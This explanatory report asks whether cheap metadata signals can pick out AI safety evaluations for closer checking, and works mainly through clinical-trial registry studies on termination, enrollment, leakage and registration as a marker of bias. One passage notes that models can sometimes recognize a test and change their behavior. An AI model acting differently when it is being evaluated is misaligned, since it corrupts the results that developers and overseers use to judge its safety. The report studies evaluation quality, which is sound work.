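# Can cheap metadata signals show which AI safety evaluations deserve scrutiny?

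## What metadata triage is and how to tell whether it works

Metadata triage is a way of choosing which studies to examine closely when nobody has time to examine them all. Someone records a few facts about every study, such as who paid for it, when it started, how many people took part and which parts of the paperwork are blank. The studies that look worst on those facts then get a slower, more expensive check. Researchers in medicine and social science have tried this for years, often with data from the public registries where investigators list clinical trials before the trials begin. Artificial intelligence now has a similar problem, because developers publish safety tests faster than outsiders can review them.

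An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual procedures as benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and uplift studies (which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help). Developers gather the results in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which describes a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers, among other things, help with chemical and biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks, refusal of harmful requests, and resistance to malicious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate entries for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its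 safeguards), hallucinations, conversations about mental health and deception of users, among other topics.

An evaluation is first-party if the developer runs it and third-party if someone independent of the developer does. A single system card can contain both kinds. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions outside testing by the research group METR alongside the company's own. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that METR and three other outside groups would assess the company's models and monitoring systems from a secure on-site environment.

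Researchers, policymakers and a few dedicated commentators read these documents. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards that came to roughly 476,000 words. The system cards among them averaged about 30,700 words, or two hours at an ordinary reading pace. Checking a result takes more work than reading it, because it may mean getting access to the model and running the test again. New cards also come out often. The two Anthropic cards just mentioned came out on September 1 and September 22, 2026, and OpenAI published the GPT-6 Sol and Luna card on October 7 and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose commentaries on system cards often reach book length, explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that he has done so many of them that he now concentrates on what is new. Metadata triage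 is meant for people who don't remember the earlier cards well enough to use that rule.

A metadata signal is a fact about a study or evaluation that someone can record without judging its content, such as the developer's name, the dates, the sample size or the presence of an outside tester. Whether the test measured the right thing is not a metadata signal, because answering that requires understanding the test. *California SB 53* (2025) already requires developers of the largest models to disclose some metadata. They must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the day they deploy a new model. The report must give the release date, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

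The line between metadata and content is not always clear. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. Checking whether a report names who paid the evaluators is close to clerical work, but deciding whether its discussion of limitations is comprehensive requires someone to read and judge it. The average score was 0.86. It fell to 0.35 for the access and resources that evaluators had, and to 0.15 for "integrity", meaning how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure only disclosure, so they can be high for a poor test or low for a good one. For example, an evaluation that had no review earns the full 2 points for review if its report discloses and justifies the lack. Missing information may also have an innocent explanation, since the California law lets developers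 redact material to protect trade secrets or security.

### What a signal might predict

"Flawed" can mean several things, and it matters a good deal which of them a signal is supposed to detect.

A clinical trial may stop early, before it has enrolled as many patients as planned. Similarly, someone may plan or begin an AI evaluation and then drop it or cut it short, perhaps because the model's release date arrives, so the result never appears or rests on fewer runs than intended.

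A study can also be completed with biased methods, meaning that its design pushes the result in one direction. Reviewers of trials assess this "risk of bias" with structured questions, such as whether treatments were assigned at random. In an AI evaluation, the question format alone can bias the result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, so a developer who reports only one format may unintentionally overstate the model's safety. Other weaknesses are very common. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance, and that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which treat trivial and catastrophic failures alike.

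Unreliable data are a separate problem, in which the numbers don't record what they are supposed to because of error or fabrication. An AI evaluation has this problem if its grading script is broken, if the simulated computer the model works on is faulty, or if the model already saw the test questions in training (Yu and colleagues discuss this as data contamination).

Last, a finding may not hold up. In social science, this usually means that another team repeats the study and gets a different answer. Another team can repeat an AI evaluation too, but people who rely on these evaluations mostly want to know whether the results carry over to real use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* attributes such failures to inflated test results and test environments that differ from the real world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some problems, such as a model's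 reliance on outdated information, may appear only after release. Campsie and colleagues point out that models can sometimes recognize a test and change their behavior.

A signal that works for one of these targets may be useless for another. Slow recruitment is a plausible sign that a clinical trial will stop early, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the investigators assigned treatments at random. A fabricated trial doesn't need to recruit real patients, so it may well finish on time with flawless paperwork. An honest, careful and complete study can still report a fluke. Similarly, a hurried schedule may predict that an AI safety evaluation will have missing results without indicating whether its multiple-choice format made the model look safer than it is. Some overlap seems likely, since people in a hurry tend to neglect more than one thing, but that would need its own evidence.

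### The measures

The vocabulary for judging a signal comes from medical testing, where Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, drew up the standard list of what a study of a test's accuracy should report. Two of the measures describe the signal's behavior on each kind of item separately:

Sensitivity = flawed items flagged ÷ all flawed items

Specificity = sound items left unflagged ÷ all sound items

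Neither of them answers the practical question, which is how often a flag is right. That depends also on the base rate, *p*, the share of all items that are flawed. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed:

Precision = sens × *p* ÷ (sens × *p* + (1 − spec) × (1 − *p*))

The top line is the share of the whole pile that is both flawed and flagged. The bottom line adds the false alarms, so it is simply the share of the pile that the signal flags. Lift compares precision with what a blind draw would achieve:

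Lift = precision ÷ *p*

A lift of 1 means that the signal does no better than picking at random. If *f* is the share of items flagged, precision equals sens × *p* ÷ *f*, and dividing by *p* gives lift = sens ÷ *f*. Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1 ÷ *f*. A signal that flags half the items has a lift of at most 2, and one that flags nearly all of them can barely do better than random. In the audit-card scores, 17 of the 20 reports scored zero on integrity. Treating that zero as a warning sign would flag 85% of the reports, so the lift could not exceed 1.18 even if every bad evaluation were among them.

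Some signals are scores rather than flags, and the usual measure of how well a score ranks items is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random flawed item above a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC compares one flawed item with one sound item, it does not depend on how rare flawed items are, so a score with a good AUC can still have very low precision if flawed items are rare.

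Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the mix of cases and the definition of the condition. This warning applies to every number borrowed from another field. A signal tested on notorious frauds and exemplary trials will look more accurate than it does on the ordinary studies where people would want to use it.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 of 200 evaluations are seriously flawed, a base rate of 10%, and a signal has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 65%. These figures are made up, but a signal of about this strength is plausible.

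| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 63 | 77 |
| Unflagged | 6 | 117 | 123 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The signal flags 14 of the 20 flawed evaluations, missing six, and 63 of the 180 sound ones. Precision is 14 ÷ 77, or 18%, so more than four in five flags are false alarms. Lift is 1.8, and the highest possible lift for a signal that flags 77 of these 200 evaluations is 2.6. Treated as a two-level score, the signal has an AUC of 0.675. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would fall to 4% if only 2% of evaluations were flawed and rise to 67% if half were.

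*Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) describes a medical triage test as one used before an existing test to decide which patients go on to it. The triage test may be less accurate than the existing test if it is simpler or cheaper. Evaluating it means finding out how much disease it misses and how many expensive tests it saves. The paper's example is the Ottawa ankle rules, a short decision aid for suspected fractures. Patients who test negative on the rules can skip the X-ray because they are unlikely to have a fracture. The metadata signal in the earlier example is much weaker. Among the 123 unflagged evaluations, 4.9% are still flawed, about half the starting rate, so the absence of a flag is not a good reason to trust an evaluation.

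The best policy also depends on how long a check takes and how much damage a missed flaw does. Suppose that a check takes *c* weeks of expert time and always finds the flaw, that a missed flaw does damage equivalent to *m* weeks of that time, and that the signal takes no time to collect. The total loss is 77*c* + 6*m* if we check only the flagged evaluations, 20*m* if we check none, and 200*c* if we check all of them. Triage beats checking none when *m* is more than 5.5 times *c*, and it beats checking everything when *m* is less than 20.5 times *c*. If a check takes one week, triage is the best of the three policies only when a missed flaw does between about 5.5 and 20.5 weeks' worth of damage. For a claim that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, the damage could be far greater, and the right policy would be to check everything.

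Outsiders rarely have that option. A group with time for 77 checks would find 14 flawed evaluations by following the flags, compared with an average of 7.7 by choosing at random. With time for only 20 checks, it would find an average of 3.6 by following the flags and 2 by choosing at random. So for a reader who can make only a fixed number of checks, any signal that takes no time to collect and has a lift above 1 helps, though sometimes only slightly.

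### Where the truth comes from

All these calculations assume that somebody knows which 20 evaluations are flawed. That knowledge comes from a reference standard, the slow, trusted check used to test the metadata signal. Under the STARD definition, it is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, so it can still contain errors. For a clinical trial it might be an inspection of the hospital's records, and for a psychology experiment a large replication. For an AI evaluation the candidates are a rerun by an independent team with full access, a close reading of the test transcripts, or the model's record after release, and these could easily disagree about the same evaluation. If the standard is wrong, the signal's measured accuracy will be wrong too. The STARD checklist also covers whether the people applying the reference standard knew the result of the test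 being evaluated, since an inspector who knows that a study was flagged may look harder and find more problems.

Checks take a lot of work, so people usually make them only where they already have a reason to. This produces the selective labels problem, in which the truth is known only for items that someone chose to check. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. The distortion can be large. Suppose reviewers check all 77 flagged evaluations in the example but only 20 of the 123 unflagged ones, and find one flaw among those 20. Calculated from the checked cases alone, sensitivity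 is 93% (14 out of 15) when it is really 70%, and specificity is 23% when it is really 65%. If the reviewers chose the 20 at random, they could scale the one flaw up to about six and get close to the true figures, though such a small sample would make the estimate imprecise. If they picked the 20 on a hunch, they could not correct the figures this way.

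## Predicting which registered trials would stop early

On ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that the US National Library of Medicine maintains, investigators record whether each clinical trial ended as planned or failed by stopping early. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and devices. Li (2025), in *Predicting Clinical Trial Completion and Success Using Machine Learning*, counted 511,843 studies in the registry in October 2024. For tens of thousands of trials, researchers can therefore compare the facts in the registry entry with how the trial ended, without inspecting the trial itself.

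An entry lists the trial's sponsor, any collaborating organizations, the sites, the rules on who may take part, the dates, the number of participants and the phase (from 1, for early safety tests, to 4, for drugs already on the market). It also gives the trial's status. A "completed" trial ended normally. A "terminated" trial enrolled at least one person, stopped early and will not resume. A "withdrawn" trial stopped before enrolling anyone, and a "suspended" one has paused but may start again. If the completion date has passed and nobody has verified the status for two years, the registry lists it as "unknown".

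### What termination means

A good trial can still be terminated. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* (Jovanovic, Gavric and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 studies of why trials fail and warns against counting negative results as failures. A trial that runs to the end and finds no benefit has still answered its question.

Trials also stop for very different reasons. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) classified the explanations that investigators gave for stopping 367 trials at German and Californian university medical centers. Investigators stopped 177 trials (48%) because too few patients enrolled, and another 64 because of problems with money, staff, supplies or administration. They stopped 79 (22%) for scientific reasons: 32 looked unlikely to show an effect, 23 had been superseded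 by evidence from elsewhere, 15 showed harm, four showed benefit and five were unspecified. For the remaining 47, investigators gave no reason or a vague one.

So about a fifth of these terminations may well have been the right decision. Investigators should stop a trial if the treatment is hurting people, but a model trained to predict termination does not distinguish such a trial from one that ran out of money. Terminated trials were, however, less likely to have reported results. In the German group, 35% of terminated trials had reported results anywhere, compared with 78% of completed ones. In the Californian group, the figures were 72% and 87%.

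### A model built on 68,999 trials

Elkin and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive modeling of clinical trial terminations using feature engineering and embedding learning*, tried to predict termination from the registry entries. They downloaded all 311,260 records in May 2019. They kept the trials that had started in 2000 or later, had ended as completed or terminated, came from one of the 25 countries with the most trials, and had nothing missing from the keyword and description fields. This left 68,999 trials, of which 11.46% had terminated. (The paper prints the number of terminated trials as 7,094, but its totals imply 7,904.)

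The researchers turned each trial's entry into 640 numbers, or features. Forty were facts such as the type of sponsor, the phase, the number of sites and the length of the eligibility rules. Another 500 measured how prominent particular keywords were, and a neural network produced the last 100 from the trial's long description. The 40 facts are the closest to metadata signals, and they predicted termination better than either of the other groups alone. The number of words in the eligibility rules ranked highest among them. A plausible explanation is that long rules exclude many patients, which makes recruitment harder.

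Elkin and Zhu's first models were right about 88.5% of the time, but only because they predicted that nearly every trial would be completed, and 88.5% of trials were. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when failures are uncommon. Elkin and Zhu then trained ten models on equal numbers of completed and terminated trials, using a different sample of completed trials for each, and combined them. The best version, which used decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.73 on trials not used in training. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 67%.

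If sensitivity and specificity were both 67%, precision would be:

Precision = 0.67 × 0.1146 ÷ (0.67 × 0.1146 + 0.33 × 0.8854) = 0.077 ÷ 0.369 = 21%

Nearly four in five of the flagged trials would finish normally. The lift is 1.8, the same as for the invented signal in the earlier worked example. For a closer estimate, the paper's overall accuracy of 63.92% and balanced accuracy of 67.20% together imply a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 63%, which puts precision at 20%. On the full set of trials, a model with these rates would flag about 28,300, including about 5,650 of the 7,904 that stopped early. Of the roughly 40,700 unflagged trials, 5.5% would also stop early.

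Precision also depends on how researchers define failure. Jovanovic and colleagues found ten definitions of a failed trial and 14 definitions of a non-failed one in the studies they reviewed. Two studies counted only terminated trials as failures and included ongoing trials in the total, and their median failure rate was 9.7%. Six others counted terminated, withdrawn, suspended and unknown trials as failures and compared them only with completed trials, and their median was 31.1%. A signal with 67% sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of 18% at the lower rate and 48% at the higher one. The studies covered different areas of medicine, so definitions don't explain all of the difference in failure rates. Still, a change in the definition of failure could more than double a signal's apparent precision without any improvement in the signal.

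### Sponsor type

The sponsor is one of the easiest facts to record about a trial, but by itself it is a weak predictor of termination. In Elkin and Zhu's data, 12.91% of trials with an industry sponsor terminated, against 11.08% of the others. The difference was larger for collaborators, the organizations that support a trial without leading it. When the main collaborator was a company, 16.85% of trials terminated, against 10.81% otherwise. Flagging every industry-sponsored trial would give a lift of 1.13 and catch 23% of the terminations, while flagging every trial with an industry collaborator would give a lift of 1.47 but catch only 16%. Whether a trial accepts healthy volunteers is a less obvious predictor, but a better one than sponsorship. Of the trials that excluded healthy volunteers, 13.5% terminated, compared with 5.6% of those that accepted them.

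In cancer research, by contrast, industry-funded trials were less likely to stop early. Zhang and DuBois (2022), in *Early Termination of Oncology Clinical Trials in the United States*, examined 8,687 trials and found that 20.1% of industry-funded trials were terminated, compared with 27.1% of those in the "other" category, which they describe as academic and foundation funding. The gap narrowed but remained after they adjusted for phase, location and cancer type.

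The reasons for stopping help explain the reversal. Poor accrual was the stated cause of 15.7% of the industry terminations and 46.7% of those in the "other" group. Multiplying these shares by the termination rates shows that about 3% of all industry-funded cancer trials stopped for lack of patients, compared with nearly 13% of the others. For all other reasons combined, industry trials stopped slightly more often, at 17% against 14%. Companies seem to be better at finding patients and perhaps quicker to drop a trial for other reasons, including commercial ones. Which tendency has the larger effect will depend on the field, so a rule based on sponsor type and learned from one set of trials could easily mislead in another. These figures don't show whether industry funding biases the results of trials that finish.

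### Why some models score higher

Better figures have been reported for later models. Kavalci and Hartshorn (2023), in *Improving clinical trial design using interpretable machine learning based prediction*, reached an AUC of 0.80 using about 112,600 treatment trials from a July 2022 copy of the registry. They counted both withdrawn and terminated trials as failures. Their sensitivity was 70.7% and their specificity 69.7%, so with about 15% of trials failing, precision was roughly 29% and lift about 1.9. That is only slightly better than the earlier model. Their comparison makes the improvement look larger because they list Elkin and Zhu's accuracy of 63.92% in the column for AUC. The earlier model's AUC was actually 0.73, and the two models predicted slightly different outcomes.

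Kavalci and Hartshorn also tested how much details from the eligibility rules improved the predictions. They added disease categories and as many as 12,864 features, each recording whether a particular condition, drug or other criterion appeared in the rules. On the same test trials, the share of correct predictions rose from 66% to 68%. The improvement was statistically significant, but basic facts about the trials' design already provided most of the model's predictive ability.

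Elkin and Zhu (2021) reported the highest AUC, 0.87, in *Understanding and predicting COVID-19 clinical trial completion vs. cessation*, but for a much smaller group of 772 COVID-19 studies. Of these, 144 were terminated, withdrawn or on hold when Elkin and Zhu collected the data in January 2021. Much of the accuracy came from separating studies that tested a treatment from the 395 that only observed people, of which just ten had stopped. A rule that flagged every study testing a treatment and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.77.

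The choice of drug also helped predict which trials would stop. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, appeared in 73 of the studies, and 46 of those stopped. This gives a precision of 63% and a lift of 3.4, far better than any sponsor rule. But nobody could have used the rule when most of these trials began. Investigators recorded the drug's name at the start, but evidence that it was neither safe nor effective accumulated later, and trials then lost funding or shut down. The model had the benefit of hindsight because it learned from some of these trials and was tested on others from the same months. There was also a selective labels problem, because half of all registered COVID-19 studies were still recruiting in January 2021 and the model's accuracy on the slower ones was unknown.

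### Fields that change after the trial ends

Hindsight can enter more directly through the registry itself. Machine-learning researchers use the term leakage when the data used to build or test a model includes information that would not be available when someone has to make a prediction. The number of participants is the clearest case. Investigators enter an estimate before a trial starts and can later replace it with the actual number, often when the trial ends. The current record of a terminated trial may therefore show a small enrollment figure that resulted from the termination and could not have been used to predict it.

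Yerunkar and colleagues avoided this by downloading old versions of each entry. They took the planned number from the first version dated on or after the trial's start, and the actual number from the end. The table gives the medians.

| | Terminated, Germany | Completed, Germany | Terminated, California | Completed, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned participants | 80 | 75 | 50 | 65 |
| Actual participants | 23 | 69 | 11 | 58 |

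In Germany, trials that were later terminated had slightly larger planned enrollments than trials that finished. Planned enrollment would have been almost useless as a warning, but a model given actual enrollment would appear to predict termination very well.

This has probably distorted much of the research. Of the studies Jovanovic and colleagues reviewed, 25 tested recorded enrollment as a predictor of failure, and 18 of those found that smaller trials failed more often. Only eight tested planned enrollment. Five of those found no significant relationship, and the other three found relationships that were not all in the same direction.

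Li predicted whether 263,448 treatment trials would complete and reached an AUC of 0.88 from structured fields alone, or 0.89 with the text of the descriptions. Some of that performance may come from fields updated after a trial stopped or was withdrawn. Enrollment was the most influential predictor. Li calls it planned enrollment, but the lowest value in the data is zero, which is implausible as a plan but natural for a withdrawn trial, and Li counted withdrawn trials as failures. Trial duration was another leading predictor, and Li calculated it from the completion date, which investigators can revise when a trial stops. It is unclear how high the AUC would be without these two fields.

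The precision figure also needs adjusting. In one version of Li's test, 86% of the trials the model predicted would fail did fail, but two in five of the trials in that test were failures. In the full set, only 15% were failures, so the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 64%. Li also used structured fields to predict whether published cancer drug trials had positive or negative results, with an AUC of only 0.72. Even with help from leakage, a model that seemed very good at predicting completion was much less informative about what the trials found.

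The other models are less exposed to leakage, though none is clearly free of it. Elkin and Zhu do not include enrollment among the features they describe for their general model, which removes the most serious problem. But they took the numbers of sites and countries from records downloaded after the trials had ended, and investigators may have added or dropped sites during a trial. The same concern applies to Kavalci and Hartshorn, who discuss only some of their features. A sponsor who cancels a trial before it opens may never finish filling in the entry, so a model could use gaps in the record to identify withdrawn trials.

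Whether a field leaks depends on when someone has to decide. A funder choosing which trials to support can use only what is known before the trials start. Someone choosing which published system cards to check can use anything in the cards, including facts that the developer settled after seeing the test results. A correction issued six months later would be leakage for that reader, since it may exist only because someone else checked the card.

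### Slow enrollment as a warning

Since lack of patients is the most common specific reason for stopping, some researchers have tried to predict recruitment directly. Poor recruitment also affects more trials than the termination figures show. *Participation in Cancer Clinical Trials* describes work by Bennette and colleagues on 787 trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute, 18% of which closed with fewer than half the patients they had aimed for.

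In a separate count, *Participation in Cancer Clinical Trials* found that one in three large phase 3 trials in the same program closed with too few patients.

In *Predicting accrual success for better clinical trial resource allocation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 57,846 trials to build a model that predicts, before a trial starts, whether it will fail for lack of patients. The AUC was 0.744 in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly set aside part of the data for testing, and 0.737 in a prospective test, which checks a model on trials later than those it learned from. The difference is well within the margin of error, so this model seems to stay accurate over time, unlike one that depends on the reputation of a particular drug. But a prospective test can miss some kinds of leakage. If investigators overwrite a field at the end of every trial, that field can reveal the outcome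 in later trials as well as earlier ones.

*Prediction of clinical trial enrollment rates* (Bieganek, Aliferis and Ma, 2022) sorted 46,724 completed US trials into those that enrolled up to 25 people a year, between 25 and 100, and more than 100, and trained models to predict each trial's group. It used predictors that should be available before a trial begins, although one, a 2018 score for the research output of the investigator's institution, postdates the older trials. The models were always tested on trials from later years than the training data. One type of model reached an average AUC of 0.78 with all the features and 0.76 with only study design, which included the phase, funder, randomization, treatment and eligibility rules. The medical topic alone gave 0.67, the characteristics of the study centers 0.62, and the population of the recruiting area 0.59. The best model of any type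 reached 0.81.

These results support using easily collected design facts, but they don't show that the model can identify failing trials. Bieganek and colleagues left out terminated trials, which probably included many of the trials with the worst recruitment. A low recruitment rate also doesn't mean that a trial missed its target, since a small safety study may need only a dozen people and enroll them on schedule.

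Once a trial is under way, its progress is a more direct signal. *Patterns of patient enrollment in randomized controlled trials* grouped 77 trials indexed under AIDS research in the United States by how quickly they enrolled patients in the first three months.

| Enrollment in the first three months | Trials | Reached target size |
|---|---|---|
| Very rapid | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Rapid | 14 | 11 (79%) |
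| Moderate | 35 | 15 (43%) |
| Slow | 20 | 4 (20%) |

Of the 77 trials, 40 missed their target. Flagging only the slow starters gives a precision of 80% and a lift of 1.5, and catches 40% of the trials that fell short. Using the four groups as a score gives an AUC of 0.75. A single count taken after three months therefore ranked these trials about as well as the larger models rank trials using hundreds of registry features, although the outcomes differ and 77 trials is a small sample. Early patients count toward the final total, which explains some of the relationship between early and final enrollment, but not all of it, because enrollment in the first month or two also correlated strongly with enrollment afterward.

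This signal appears only after the sponsor has opened sites and patients have joined a trial that may never produce an answer. A slow start can also be temporary. In *A Bayesian model with seasonal effects for predicting accrual in clinical trials*, Rahman, Saif and colleagues (2025) point out that forecasts usually assume a constant rate of enrollment and miss seasonal changes, which their model allows for. Enrollment is therefore best compared with the pace expected at that time of year. Very fast enrollment can also be a bad sign, because the patients may be invented.

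The accuracy of early warnings is also hard to measure because researchers may act on them. *Prediction and monitoring of accrual and rate of underrepresented biomedical research group* recommends tracking enrollment so that researchers can change how they recruit if the trial is heading for a shortfall. If the change works, the trial reaches its target and the warning looks like a false alarm. For AI evaluations, a comparable signal would require developers to announce a test and its planned size before running it and to publish their progress, since a finished system card shows a slow start only if the developer chooses to report it.

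## Sponsor, registration and design as signs of biased trials

ClinicalTrials.gov records whether a trial stopped early but not whether its methods were biased, so researchers who want to predict bias need someone to read each trial and judge it. They often take these judgments from systematic reviews, which collect the trials on a medical question. Reviewers using the standard tool from Cochrane, an international organization that publishes such reviews, rate each trial's risk of bias as low, high or unclear on several points. "Unclear" often means only that the published report left out the details.

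### Registration

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required investigators to register a trial publicly before enrolling anyone, but many still don't. Lindsley, Fusco and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias*, looked for registry entries for 1,177 trials published in 2005 or later, drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews on subjects such as eye disease, skin conditions and back pain. They found entries for 368 trials (31%). Investigators had registered only 135 trials before the first patient joined or within a month afterward.

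The table gives a risk ratio for each type of bias. This is the share of registered trials that reviewers rated as high or unclear risk, divided by the same share for unregistered trials. A ratio below 1 means registered trials looked better.

| Type of bias | What can go wrong | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | The order of treatments isn't truly random | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) |
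| Allocation concealment | Staff can foresee which treatment the next patient will get | 0.64 (0.57–0.72) |
| Performance | Patients and staff know who is getting which treatment | 0.65 (0.58–0.72) |
| Detection | The people measuring outcomes know it too | 0.70 (0.62–0.78) |
| Attrition | Outcome data are missing for some patients | 1.02 (0.89–1.17) |
| Reporting | Investigators report only some of the outcomes | 0.62 (0.53–0.73) |

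Registered trials did better on everything except missing data, which investigators cannot fully control because patients die, move away or withdraw. Registration on time was a better sign than late registration. Reviewers rated allocation concealment as high or unclear risk in 36% of the trials registered on time and 53% of those registered late. For performance bias, the figures were 34% and 60%. Registered trials were also larger, with a median of 120 participants compared with 60 for the others, and more of them tested drugs. The differences in bias remained after Lindsley and colleagues adjusted for size, type of treatment, region and several other factors.

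Each of these ratios describes one type of bias. The overall rating is more useful for triage. A trial is rated high risk overall if it is at high risk of any important type of bias, and low risk only if it is at low risk of all of them.

| | Low | Unclear | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 45 (12%) | 141 (38%) | 182 (49%) | 368 |
| Unregistered | 29 (4%) | 261 (32%) | 519 (64%) | 809 |
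| All | 74 (6%) | 402 (34%) | 701 (60%) | 1,177 |

The paper's abstract gives a risk ratio of 0.29 for an overall rating of high or unclear, which sounds as if registered trials were 71% less likely to get one. They were only 9% less likely. Reviewers gave that rating to 88% of registered trials and 96% of unregistered ones, and the first share divided by the second is 0.91. The figure of 0.29 compares the small shares of low-risk trials instead:

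(29 ÷ 809) ÷ (45 ÷ 368) = 0.036 ÷ 0.122 = 0.29

Lindsley and colleagues used these "inverse estimates" because so few trials were at low risk, which they explain in their methods but not in the abstract. The other unadjusted ratios for the overall rating are also inverse estimates. For example, the ratio of 0.71 for high risk against low or unclear risk is the share of unregistered trials that were not rated high risk (36%) divided by the same share for registered trials (51%).

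Lack of registration is a weak flag for high risk of bias. Of the 809 trials it flags, 519 (64%) are at high risk, compared with a base rate of 60%, so the lift is only 1.08. The flag catches 74% of the high-risk trials, but mainly because it covers 69% of all trials. Its specificity is 39% and its AUC is 0.57. Nearly half of the registered trials are also at high risk, so it would be a mistake to skip them. Counting unclear trials as flawed too reduces the lift to 1.03, because 94% of the trials then qualify.

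Registration is more useful for finding the few sound trials. Of the registered trials, 12% were at low risk of bias, compared with 6% of all trials (a lift of 1.9).

Lindsley and colleagues say their findings agree with an earlier study of 693 fertility trials, which found that registered trials did significantly better on three types of bias. Yet that study is titled *Clinical trial registration was not an indicator for low risk of bias*, perhaps because a clear statistical difference does not necessarily make registration a useful flag.

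In heart research, most trials are registered, so flagging the unregistered ones would miss most of the trials at unclear or high risk of bias. *Methodological Quality and Risk of Bias Assessment of Cardiovascular Disease Research* (Baasan, Freihat and colleagues, 2022) rated a random sample of 250 trials published in 2017. Of these, 209 were registered and 177 were at unclear or high risk overall, so at least 136 of the 177 were registered. Registered trials still had much lower odds of an unclear or high rating than unregistered ones (odds ratio 0.06). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. The odds were also lower for trials at several centers than at one (0.39) and for drug trials than for others (0.53). Sample size, funding source and having a committee to monitor the data had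 no clear relationship with the overall rating.

The odds ratio of 0.06 is very imprecise, despite its apparent strength, because it rests on just 41 unregistered trials. Even if all 41 were at unclear or high risk, flagging them would give a lift of 1.41 and catch only 23% of the 177 trials at unclear or high risk. The flag therefore covers too few of the heart trials to find most of the problems, whereas in Lindsley's data it covers so many trials that it doesn't discriminate well.

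### Registered trials give reviewers more to read

These relationships may partly reflect how reviewers rate trials. Lindsley and colleagues point out that a registry entry gives reviewers extra information about a trial. If the journal article leaves out a detail and the registry supplies it, a reviewer may change a rating from unclear to low risk of bias, even though the investigators ran the trial no better than anyone else.

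Reporting bias is the clearest case. To tell whether investigators left out disappointing outcomes, a reviewer needs a record of what they planned to measure, and the registry is an obvious place to find one. Reviewers rated reporting bias as unclear in 17% of registered trials and 44% of unregistered ones. When Lindsley and colleagues grouped the unclear trials with the low-risk ones, the ratio for reporting bias rose from 0.62 to 1.36 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.88). Registered trials may therefore be more likely to be rated high-risk for reporting bias, because the reviewer can see when investigators departed from their plan.

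The problem could be worse in the heart trials. Baasan and colleagues could not find registry entries or protocols for some trials and had difficulty judging selective reporting in them. They also rated a trial's overall risk of bias as low only if it was low on every point. A trial without an entry would therefore be unlikely to get a low overall rating, however well its investigators ran it. Registration would then be almost part of the reference standard it is supposed to predict.

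It is uncertain how much this matters in Lindsley's data. The Cochrane reviewers gave registration numbers for only 180 of the 368 registered trials, so they may well have rated many trials without opening the registry. Registration status also takes some work to collect. Lindsley's team had to find the other 188 registrations, with two people matching trials to registry entries by investigator, dates, size and design.

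One way to avoid the circularity is to ignore the ratings and compare the trials' results. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) did this in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, using meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials of the same treatment. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from trials that were unregistered or registered late by the odds ratio from trials registered on time. They averaged these ratios across 32 meta-analyses with 165 trials in total. An odds ratio below 1 meant the treatment helped, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 meant the late and unregistered trials made treatments look better than the trials registered on time did.

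On average, the odds ratio in trials registered late or not at all was 0.81 times that in trials registered on time. If the trials registered on time gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the others would give about 0.65. But the confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Late and unregistered trials may also differ in size and funding, and Dechartres and colleagues had too few trials to separate these explanations. They argue that even a statistically significant result would not justify excluding trials from reviews because of their registration status. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a later review of trials of exercise after knee replacement, also found that trials registered on time reported smaller effects, and that they had lower risk-of-bias ratings.

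### Small trials and single centers

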